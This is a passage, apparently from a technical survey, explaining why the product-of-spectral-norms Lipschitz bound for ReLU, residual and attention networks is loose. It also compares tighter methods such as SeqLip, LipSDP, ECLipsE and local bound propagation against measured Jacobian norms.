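A random matrix of this kind barely changes the length of a typical vector and doubles the length only in a few directions. A vector that the first matrix doubles is typical for the second, so the two matrices together lengthen it by a factor of about 2. The largest factor for any vector is 2.6. For large N, the norm of the product of N matrices grows only like the square root of N. The average growth per layer therefore tends to 1, as *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) also derives, while the product bound uses a factor of 2 for every layer.

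*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studied ReLU networks with random weights, d inputs, one output and hidden layers of equal width. It found that the Lipschitz constant is of order √d with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, its lower bound was √d/4, but its upper bound grew by a factor of about 4.2 per layer, which left open whether the true constant grows exponentially with depth.

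*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Lipschitz constant of a very wide random ReLU network without bias terms is of order √(d · ln(eL)), where d is the input dimension and L is the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of only 1.8. The same nine extra layers multiply the product bound by about 11,600, because each weight matrix has a norm of about 2.83. The bound overstates growth by a factor of 2 per layer because the directions that successive layers stretch most are not aligned. The remaining factor of √2 comes from ReLU, which on average removes half of a vector's squared length.

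When the constant terms are random and come from common distributions, such as the normal, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound with a term that grows like √L, which is still much slower than exponential growth. However, their exact result requires a width of order dL⁶ · ln(eL). For a small colour image with 3,072 values and ten hidden layers, this is about ten billion units per layer, times an unspecified constant. Both results are also for untrained networks, and training may align layers that started out independent.

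### ReLU units are not all on at once

At any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, with a slope of 1, or off, with a slope of 0. The network's Jacobian at that input is

W_N D_(N−1) W_(N−1) … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The product bound replaces every D with its largest possible norm, 1. This is valid, but often no input turns on all the units that the worst case needs.

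The smallest example is the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1, so each has a spectral norm of √2 and the product bound is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1 because the two units are never active for the same input.

Kuang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Multiplying the two layers' bounds gives a million. But y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

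The product bound ignores the biases, the constant terms that determine where each unit turns on. In another of their examples, 100 ReLU units all receive x with weight 1, and their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both layers have a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half the units turn on at x = −1 and the other half at x = 1, and the slope between those points is −50. The two networks have the same weights, so a bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 50 for both, even though the first network's output never changes.

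Rescaling can also inflate the bound without changing the network's function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves every output the same. Two identity layers of two units each, with ReLU between them, have a product bound of 1. Rescaling one unit this way changes the layers' norms to 1,000 and 1, which raises the bound to 1,000. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

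Rescaling a network's units can also lower the product bound without changing the network's function. A dense network with three weight matrices, trained on MNIST, had a product bound of 26.78. Searching for the best scale for each unit lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, an algorithm that analyses the layers jointly, took nearly five minutes to reach 17.88. Badly chosen scales therefore accounted for more than half of the excess that ECLipsE removed in this network.

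### Residual branches may oppose their input

For a residual block x + f(x), the addition rule covers the case where f(x) always points in the same direction as x. If f instead rotates a two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees, f(x) is perpendicular to x, and the block stretches every vector by √2, while the rule gives 2. Over 24 such blocks, the true constant is 4,096 and the product bound is about 17 million.

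A branch that opposes its input makes the gap larger. The convex potential layer, which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) W ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The part after the minus sign has a Lipschitz bound of 2, so the addition rule gives 3 for the block. But the block's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) W D Wᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and D again marks the units that are on. The eigenvalues of W D Wᵀ lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its norm is at most 1. For a network of twelve such blocks, multiplying the block bounds gives 3¹², or 531,441, although the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

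The proof works because W appears on both sides of D and because ReLU never has a negative slope. An ordinary residual block has two unrelated weight matrices, so its branch can reinforce the input.

### Attention bounds combine several worst cases

The bound for a single attention layer already combines worst cases. If we measure changes by the largest change in any token, Emadi's bound for one head with V and A of norm 1 can be as large as 1 + 2R². One R² covers the change in a token's own query, and the other covers the changes in the keys.

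Changes to the query and changes to the keys can't both have their maximum effect in this example. Let Q = K = V = 1, and place one token at 0 and many others in equal numbers at 2 and −2. The token at 0 divides its attention equally between the two groups, which makes its output as sensitive as possible to its query. But its query is zero, so small changes in the keys don't affect its scores. Its output can move by up to 1 + R² = 5 times the largest token change, while the bound is 9 times that change.

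The other tokens give almost all their attention to tokens at their own position, so their attention weights barely respond to small changes, but Euclidean bounds that add up the rows use the worst value for every row. The bound is looser still because its radius is the largest token length the earlier layers could produce. If that length is 2 but the actual tokens have length 1, the bound is 9 instead of 3.

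Multiple heads make the bound looser still when they respond to different parts of the input. Suppose each of 12 heads reads its own 64 of a token's 768 coordinates, has a Lipschitz constant of L, and writes its result to its own 64 output coordinates. Any change to the input is split among the heads, and each head stretches its share by a factor of at most L, so the constant of the whole layer is L. The two bounds for multiple heads give 12L and about 3.5L. Over twelve such layers without residual connections, these bounds overstate the constant by factors of about nine trillion and three million.

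However, the worst cases of successive attention layers sometimes coincide. The previous section's network of four attention layers without normalization had a bound of 176,800, with changes measured by the token that moves most. Let Q = K = V = 1 again, with one token at 0 and many others split equally between 1 and −1. The token at 0 stays there in every layer, while the residual connections push the others outward, to distances from 0 of about 1.76, 3.52 and 7.03. Each layer multiplies a small movement of the token at 0 by 1 + R², where R is the outer tokens' distance from 0 as they enter that layer. The product of the four factors is about 5,500, so the bound is at most about 32 times too large.

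### When the product bound is exact

Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound for a single dense layer followed by an activation function is exact for almost every square weight matrix, because some input puts every unit at its steepest slope at once. The bound can become loose when a second weight matrix is added.

In a deeper ReLU network, the product bound is exact if the vector each layer stretches most passes through units that are on and then points in the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the vector (1, 1) most, by a factor of 3. If ten such layers have ReLU between them, the input (1, 1) keeps every unit on and each layer triples it, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A large product bound therefore isn't necessarily loose.

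The product bound is also exact if each layer stretches all directions equally. For example, square orthogonal weight matrices preserve the length of every vector. If the activation functions also preserve the length of every small change, the whole network does too, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, which equals the product bound.

The product bound can be loose when a network's width changes. Luo and colleagues show that a semi-orthogonal matrix, whose rows or columns are perpendicular and have length 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever its shape. But if the matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, it sends some directions to zero. In a network that widens and then narrows, these may be the directions that carry the signal. For example, if one layer turns x into (x, 0) and the next returns only the second coordinate, the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the product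 bound is 1.

### What ReLU networks with a small product bound cannot compute

The looseness matters more because training cannot always remove it. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that for some simple functions, no choice of weights in a ReLU network makes the bound exact.

One theorem, which uses the ℓ∞ norm, considers a network's slope along a straight line through the input space. The sum of all the changes in slope, plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two ends, is at most twice the product bound. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, which contributes 2, and the two ends contribute 1 each. The total is 4, so every ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2.

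A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many turns it has. With nine turns, the total is 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so the product bound must be at least 10. Certified radii from that bound are at most a tenth of those the true constant would give.

Huster and colleagues also show that the data don't impose this limit. If examples from different classes are always more than a distance c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and remains correct for every perturbation smaller than c/2. In MNIST, 95% of the images are a Euclidean distance of at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a robustness radius of about 2. Huster and colleagues build the function in their proof around the individual examples and expect it to do poorly on new ones.

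They then trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product bound. The penalty increased the certified radii at first, but a stronger penalty reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, which suggests the networks were too restricted to fit the data. Adding layers helped only slightly.

Huster and colleagues extend their theorem to Euclidean distance by relying on the claim that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This claim is false for the single-column matrix (1, 1)ᵀ, whose ℓ∞ norm is 1 and spectral norm is √2.

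Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, gave a separate proof for the Euclidean case. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Computing the gradient means multiplying backwards through the layers, and no layer can make it longer, so every layer must preserve its length exactly. ReLU does so only if every unit that affects the output is on, and then the network is linear. The network must also be linear with any other activation function that acts on each number separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

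### Sorting instead of ReLU

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. The network is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

With groups of two, GroupSort can compute the absolute value with a product bound of 1:

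1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and by −1/√2. This layer has a norm of 1.
2. Sort the two numbers in ascending order, which gives −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2.
3. Multiply them by −1/√2 and 1/√2 and add the results. This layer also has a norm of 1, and the output is |x|.

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with limits on the ℓ∞ norms of their weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. The first layer's limit depends on the norm used to measure the input, which can be Euclidean. They left open whether the same is true with limits on the spectral norms instead. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a different family of 1-Lipschitz networks that also use GroupSort.

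Anil and colleagues compared the activation functions by training networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 on a task where the best possible function is a set of cones with slope 1 and the best possible score is 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, networks using ReLU scored 0.51, those sorting in pairs scored 0.87, and those sorting the whole layer scored 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00, respectively.

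In an experiment on MNIST, ReLU and GroupSort networks were trained with orthonormal weights and a product bound of 10. The largest Jacobian norm observed in the ReLU network was about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. Under tight Lipschitz constraints, up to about 10% of the ReLU network's units were on for every training image, so those units did no nonlinear processing.

### Training against the product bound

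Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound can be a good training constraint even though it is loose on ordinary networks. A large network can usually compute nearly the same function with many different weights, so a penalty on the bound can push training towards weights for which the bound is tighter. They prove this only for linear networks that return their input unchanged. For other networks it is a hypothesis that they tested by experiment.

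They also replace ReLU with a function that turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). Its slopes are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add to 1, so it preserves the length of every small change. A weighted sum of cos x and sin x can reproduce a sine wave with any shift, so the layers don't need biases, which the product bound would ignore. During training, they add the product bound to the loss with an adjustable weight, which they increase when the bound is above its target and reduce when it is below.

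On MNIST, they compared this method with four designs that guarantee their Lipschitz bound by construction, at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. This method had the lowest training loss at the seven largest targets, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. At a target of 100, Sandwich layers were the best of the four designs but had 2.5 times the loss of this method.

They also applied the same penalty to an ordinary ReLU network. At a target of 10, its loss was 7.5 times that of Sandwich layers, but at targets of about 60 and above it was slightly lower. The penalty alone therefore made the product bound competitive at high targets. At low targets, the activation function mattered much more, which fits the limits that Huster et al. and Anil et al. had proved for ReLU.

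These differences had little effect on test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. Kuang and colleagues don't report certified accuracy, and their networks had no attention layers and only 100 units in each hidden layer.

A second experiment showed a clearer benefit. Networks were trained to compress and reconstruct MNIST images, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a norm that each network learned. The new method's training error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method. None of the other constrained networks improved on the linear method by more than about 0.5%, although some used sorting activations that also preserve length.

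## Can a tighter bound be computed for a trained network?

A tighter bound needs information that the product bound discards, such as how well the layers' most-stretched directions line up and which units can be on together. Some algorithms for dense ReLU networks use part of this information, but they take more computation. No efficient algorithm is likely to use all of it, because computing the exact constant is NP-hard. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved this result, which means that an algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known.

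### What the hardness result rules out

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The proof uses networks that add up the outputs of their ReLU units. At any input, the gradient of such a network is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up a subset of the weight vectors. With 100 units, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. Finding the one with the longest sum is equivalent to maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, a known NP-hard problem.

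The theorem is about computing the constant exactly for every network. It doesn't rule out algorithms that are exact on small networks, networks whose design fixes the constant in advance, or upper bounds that are close but not exact. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* adds that even a good approximation is hard to compute in the worst case, but this doesn't show that approximation is hard for the networks people train.

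### SeqLip: checking neighbouring layers

Scaman and Virmaux also proposed SeqLip, which accounts for the alignment between neighbouring layers:

1. Decompose each weight matrix into its singular values and the directions that go with them.
2. Divide each matrix between the two pairs of neighbours it belongs to, giving each pair the square roots of its singular values. The first and last matrices belong to one pair only and stay whole.
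3. For each pair, put a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between the two parts, and find the slopes between 0 and 1 that make the spectral norm largest.
4. Multiply the results for all the pairs.

Two random directions in a wide layer are almost perpendicular, but ReLU can bring them closer together by turning off the units where their signs differ. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the best choice of slopes raises the alignment to 1/π, or about 0.32, as the width grows. If each matrix has one dominant singular value and random directions, SeqLip divides the product bound by about π for every activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so its bound shrinks by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

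The improvement on trained networks was smaller. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, for which they could also search a grid of inputs for the largest Jacobian norm:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip removes much of the excess, lowering the estimate for AlexNet from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. Its estimate can still be too high because it chooses the activation slopes for each pair of adjacent layers separately, even if no input produces them all at once. For a ten-layer network with two inputs, SeqLip's estimate is 144 times the value found by grid search. A grid search can only underestimate the constant, but Scaman and Virmaux consider it a very good approximation with two inputs.

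SeqLip gives a valid upper bound if step 3 tries every on-off pattern, but Scaman and Virmaux do this only for layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers they use gradient ascent, which may miss the maximum and return a number that is too small. For very large layers, including those of AlexNet, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Gradient ascent came within 0.01% of the full search on the small networks, but this accuracy isn't guaranteed on other networks, so the AlexNet figure is an estimate and can't be used to certify robustness.

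### LipSDP: one inequality for the whole network

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which gives a guaranteed bound. It relies on slope restriction, the fact that the slope of an activation function stays within fixed limits. For ReLU the limits are 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by u, its output therefore changes by some amount a between 0 and u, which one can write as

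a(u − a) ≥ 0.

Slope restriction implies that a is no larger than u in absolute value and never has the opposite sign to u. The product bound uses only the first of these facts.

The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows why the sign matters. Its product bound is 2 and its true constant is 1. Let the input change by h, and let the two units' outputs change by a and b. The second unit receives −x, so its input changes by −h. Slope restriction gives

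a(h − a) ≥ 0 and b(−h − b) ≥ 0.

The output changes by a + b, and simple algebra shows that

h² − (a + b)² = 2a(h − a) + 2b(−h − b) + (h − a + b)².

None of the three terms on the right can be negative, so (a + b)² is at most h². The output therefore never changes by more than the input does, and the Lipschitz bound is exactly 1.

LipSDP automates the search for such a proof. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, let h be the change in the input, u = W₁h the change in the units' inputs, and a the change in their outputs. The method looks for the smallest ρ, together with a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit, such that

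ρ‖h‖² − ‖W₂a‖² − 2 Σᵢ tᵢ aᵢ(uᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 0 for all vectors h and a.

Whenever the changes obey slope restriction, the sum is at least zero, so ‖W₂a‖² can't exceed ρ‖h‖² and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. In the example, ρ and both multipliers are 1. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in h and a, so the condition is equivalent to the matrix

[ ρI, −W₁ᵀT ; −TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

having no negative eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Minimizing ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of problem for which solvers can find the global minimum. A deeper network needs a larger matrix with further blocks for each layer.

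The bound may still exceed the true constant, because LipSDP does not use the biases. For the earlier network of 100 ReLU units with alternating output weights, solving the program by hand gives a bound of 50, half the product bound. This bound is exact when the biases also alternate, but the true constant is 0 when they are equal. Kuang and colleagues point out that bounds from semidefinite methods have to cover the worst-case biases, and that the resulting error can grow exponentially in deep networks.

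### A correction, and a doubtful lower bound

Fazlyab and colleagues described three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, as above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster but looser. LipSDP-Network, supposedly the tightest, adds a constraint for each pair of units.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that LipSDP-Network is invalid. Its extra constraints require the difference between two units' outputs to change in the same direction as the difference between their inputs, and by no more. Two ReLU units in different states can violate this. If one unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1, the first output stays at 0 and the second rises to 1. The difference between the inputs (first minus second) increases by 0.5, while the difference between the outputs falls by 1.

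This mistake can make the bound meaningless. Pauli and colleagues constructed a two-unit network that closely follows a cosine curve and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number as a bound for it. The variants with one multiplier per unit or per layer remain valid.

Fazlyab and colleagues also state that their bounds for networks trained on MNIST almost equal the true constants. They compare the bounds with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. This norm is a lower bound if some input turns on every unit, but otherwise it can exceed the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but the norm of the product is 2. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how tight LipSDP is on their ReLU networks.

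### From hundreds of units to tens of thousands

LipSDP is slow on large networks. LipSDP-Neuron took Fazlyab and colleagues 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. They also bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Multiplying assumes perfect alignment, as the product bound does, but only where the network was split. LipSDP can still give a far tighter bound than the product bound in deep random networks. Kuang and colleagues cite a 100-layer example from the LipSDP paper in which the product bound was more than 10²⁰ times too large.

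*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) avoids the cuts. Each layer connects only to its neighbours, so the large matrix in LipSDP has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and next to it. ECLipsE uses this structure to replace the single large condition with an equivalent sequence of small ones, each about the size of one layer. It goes through the layers in order and chooses each layer's multipliers to suit the next weight matrix. This may miss the best combination for the whole network, but the resulting bounds were close to those of LipSDP-Neuron.

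A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula:

1. Start with F = W₁W₁ᵀ.
2. Let s be the spectral norm of F, and set λ = 2/s.
3. Compute M = λI − (λ²/4)F.
4. Replace F with W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, where W is the next weight matrix, and return to step 2 unless this was the last one.
5. Return the square root of the spectral norm of F.

For the absolute value, ECLipsE-Fast returns √2, or about 1.41, while the full ECLipsE approaches the exact value of 1.

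The formula also limits how much ECLipsE-Fast can improve on the product bound. The eigenvalues of M⁻¹ lie between s/2 and s, so each hidden layer can at most halve the squared bound, which lowers the bound itself by a factor of at most √2. For a network with 50 weight matrices, each with norm 2, the product bound is 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and the ECLipsE-Fast bound can't be lower than about 47 million, even if the true constant is small.

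Xu and Sivaranjani give formulas for how the computation grows with the number of layers and their width:

| Method | Twice as many layers | Twice the width |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | 16 times the work | 16 times the work |
| ECLipsE | 2 times | 16 times |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2 times | 8 times |

In the ECLipsE paper's tests on random networks with 80 units per layer, LipSDP-Neuron exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast both handled 100 layers. For 50 layers of 1,000 units, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds. ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300. LipDiff, another method designed to scale semidefinite bounds to larger networks, gave bounds 10 to 100 times larger than the product bound on moderately sized networks and up to a million times larger on some with 50 layers.

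For shallow trained networks, the extra computation tightens the bound less. ECLipsE lowered the product bound of the previous section's three-matrix MNIST network by only a third, and rescaling the units achieved more than half of that reduction. Kuang and colleagues add that after training with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, rescaling can tighten the bound almost as much as ECLipsE or LipSDP. Unlike LipSDP-Layer, LipSDP-Neuron has a separate multiplier for each unit, so it finds the best scales automatically.

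These methods were built for dense networks. One can write a convolutional layer as a dense one, but the resulting matrix is huge. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks to future work.

### Why a small neighbourhood helps

A certificate for one image needs a bound only in a ball around that image, and inside a small ball most ReLU units can't change state. If a unit's input is 0.8 at the centre and can move by at most 0.3 within the ball, the unit stays on and its slope is 1. If the input is −0.8 with the same limit, it stays off and its slope is 0. If no unit can change state, the network is linear inside the ball and its local Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of a single matrix.

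A local calculation also takes the biases into account. In the 100-unit network with alternating biases, only half the units are on within 0.5 of x = 0, so the local constant is 50. Within 0.5 of x = 3, all of them are on, their slopes cancel and the local constant is 0. LipSDP gives 50 in both places.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines this idea with the semidefinite method. At each layer, it uses a Lipschitz bound on the network up to that layer to limit the range of each unit's input. This range gives narrower limits on the unit's slope, which tighten the bounds for the next layer. The computation still grows only linearly with the number of layers. As the ball shrinks, the bounds approach the Jacobian norm at its centre.

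Bound propagation does something similar without a semidefinite program. It carries lower and upper limits forward through the network to find the possible slopes, then multiplies backwards through the layers to limit every entry of the Jacobian. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* uses linear functions instead of fixed numbers as the limits, which preserves some of the dependence between units. It measures input changes in the ℓ∞ norm and scales to networks far too large for exact methods. Kuang and colleagues note that the method becomes uninformative in large regions, where most units can be either on or off.

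The certified radius can't exceed the radius of the ball, but enlarging the ball can raise the local bound. Suppose the margin is 1.4 and the local bound is 5 in a ball of radius 0.1. The margin formula gives 0.198, but the certified radius is only 0.1. If the bound rises to 10 in a ball of radius 0.2, the formula gives 0.099, so the larger ball is slightly worse. The best certificate comes from a ball between these two sizes.

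Exact methods also benefit from small regions. LipMIP, the algorithm in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, represents each undecided unit by a binary variable and uses an integer-programming solver to find the largest gradient norm in the region. Units whose state is fixed need no variable. One test network, which distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, had three hidden layers of 20 units. Those 60 units have about 10¹⁸ on-off patterns, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

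The same paper used LipMIP to check faster estimators on small networks with two inputs. As the layers became wider, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the absolute error of the faster estimators kept growing. *LipBaB* also computes an exact answer, by dividing the region into smaller pieces until the bounds on the pieces are tight enough. Kuang and colleagues also mention a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and colleagues that wraps an exponential-time search around a semidefinite program to reduce the error from ignoring biases.

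### What carries over to attention

These methods suit the dense parts of a transformer but not attention. LipSDP treats each activation as a function of one number with fixed slope limits, but each softmax output depends on all the scores. This obstacle is manageable. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the softmax is the gradient of a convex function, so as a whole it obeys an inequality of the same form as slope restriction.

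The products in an attention layer are harder to bound because both factors depend on the input. The layer multiplies queries by keys, then attention weights by values. The slope of the product qk with respect to q is k, which has no fixed limit. Any method must therefore first limit the size of the tokens or restrict the input to a neighbourhood.

Within a neighbourhood, a verifier can bound each product above and below by linear functions. If q and k both lie between 1 and 3, the standard linear bounds at the midpoint, q = k = 2, are 3 and 5, while the true product is 4. If both lie between 1.9 and 2.1, the bounds there are 3.99 and 4.01. Narrowing the ranges tenfold shrinks the gap between the bounds 100-fold, so small neighbourhoods help with products as well as with ReLU units.

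But errors still build up quickly because a score is a sum of many products and the softmax exponentiates it. If each of two scores can be 1 higher or lower, the ratio of their attention weights can change by a factor of about 7.4 in either direction. Treating the weights as independent loosens the bounds further. Suppose two tokens both have the value 1, and each weight can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is always 1 because the weights sum to 1, but separate limits on the weights allow anything from 0.6 to 1.4.

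Verifiers for transformers usually bound the final scores directly over all allowed inputs, without computing a Lipschitz constant. Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first one in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), using linear upper and lower bounds for the products and the softmax. They tested it on sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, letting the vectors for one or two words in a sentence move within a small ball. They also removed LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, the step that can magnify small changes most.

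Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, replaced the linear limits with zonotopes, sets that record which quantities share a source of uncertainty. Their verifier certified average radii up to 28 times larger than the earlier one did, and they tested it on models with up to 12 layers, though with much shorter token vectors than BERT's. It also certified some predictions against an attacker who can replace every word in a sentence with a synonym. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended region splitting to the products in small vision transformers.

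## How far are the bounds from the sensitivity that is measured?

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the product bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, and compared it with the largest Jacobian norm at 200,000 training images. The bound was larger by about 40 orders of magnitude. Not all of this gap is an error in the bound, because four different quantities are involved, each at least as large as the next:

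- the product bound
- the global Lipschitz constant, which is the network's steepest slope at any input
- the local Lipschitz constant near the data
- the output change that a particular small perturbation causes, divided by the size of the perturbation

Only the gap between the product bound and the global constant is looseness, which a better algorithm could remove without changing the network. The global constant exceeds the local one because the network is steeper in some places than in others. A local certificate can use the smaller local constant. For example, the earlier network of 100 ReLU units with alternating biases has a product bound of 100, a global constant of 50, and a local constant of 0 within 0.5 of x = 3.

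Small random noise can change a network's output far less than the local constant allows, even when that constant is exact. In a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the Jacobian stretches at most 10 perpendicular directions and sends all the others to zero. Small random noise therefore typically moves the output 17.5 times less than the worst perturbation of the same length if the Jacobian stretches all 10 directions equally, and 55 times less if it stretches only one. A certificate can't be tightened to reflect this gap, because an adversary doesn't choose directions at random.

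For a 784-pixel handwritten digit, the same calculation gives factors of 9 to 28. This roughly agrees with the early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise about 17 times as large as the adversarial changes.

### Estimating the constant from below

The simplest estimate is the largest Jacobian norm over a set of data points. It is slow to compute for large networks. For ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing one for every training image takes nearly as much computation as training the network.

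Comparing pairs of data points avoids computing Jacobians but gives a lower value, because it averages the slope along the line between the two points. Late in training, the largest value from any pair was 8.8 for one small dense network, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4.

An optimizer can also search for inputs where the Jacobian norm is larger. Luo and colleagues do this with Adam, and their method requires a twice-differentiable network. It fails on ReLU networks because their Jacobian is constant wherever no unit changes state, so the gradient of its norm is zero almost everywhere and gives Adam no direction to follow.

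Attacks give a third estimate, because if an attack moves the input by δ and the output by Δ, the Lipschitz constant is at least ‖Δ‖/‖δ‖. Khromov and Singh attacked five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using perturbations of size up to 0.5 and 1,000 steps per image. The table gives the largest value over the training images. Width is the number of channels in the first layer.

| Width | Jacobian norm, original images | Jacobian norm, attacked images | Output change divided by perturbation size |
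|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

Per unit of perturbation, the attack changed the output by 79% to 83% of the largest Jacobian norm at the original images. For these networks, the measured local sensitivity is therefore close to the effect of an attack, at least at the images where the Jacobian norm is largest. The largest Jacobian norm was higher at the attacked images than at the original images in only three of the six networks, and by no more than 5%.

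### From a toy network to ImageNet

When a network has only two inputs, researchers can search the whole input region densely. Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 45 points from three overlapping classes. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a million points covering the region. Doubling the region's width and height didn't change the 144.2. The product bound was 389.1.

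In this network, the looseness of the bound therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.7, while the difference between the whole region and the training points accounts for a factor of only 1.06. The network is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries. Khromov and Singh use this to explain why norms at training points can be a good guide to the steepest slope in the region.

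They found a similar pattern in networks with more inputs. For a dense network trained on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 signals of 40 numbers each, they extended the search to about a million points, including test examples and weighted averages of pairs of examples. The largest norm was still much closer to the estimate from the training points than to the product bound.

For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms were averaged in pairs. The Jacobian norms at these averages were generally higher than those across the whole training set, but by less than a factor of two.

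These results support using Jacobian norms to describe a network's behaviour near its data. They don't show how much of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50 comes from a loose bound and how much from steep regions far from any photograph, because nobody can search 150,528 input dimensions as densely as two. Most of the gap probably comes from the loose bound. When Scaman and Virmaux used a grid to search ten-layer networks with only two inputs, the product bound was more than 1,000 times too large.

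Khromov and Singh's upper value for ResNet50 is also slightly too low to be a proven bound. They assign max pooling a constant of 1, but the standard ResNet50 uses overlapping 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, whose constant is 2. This factor of 2 makes no practical difference to a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

### Training, depth and width

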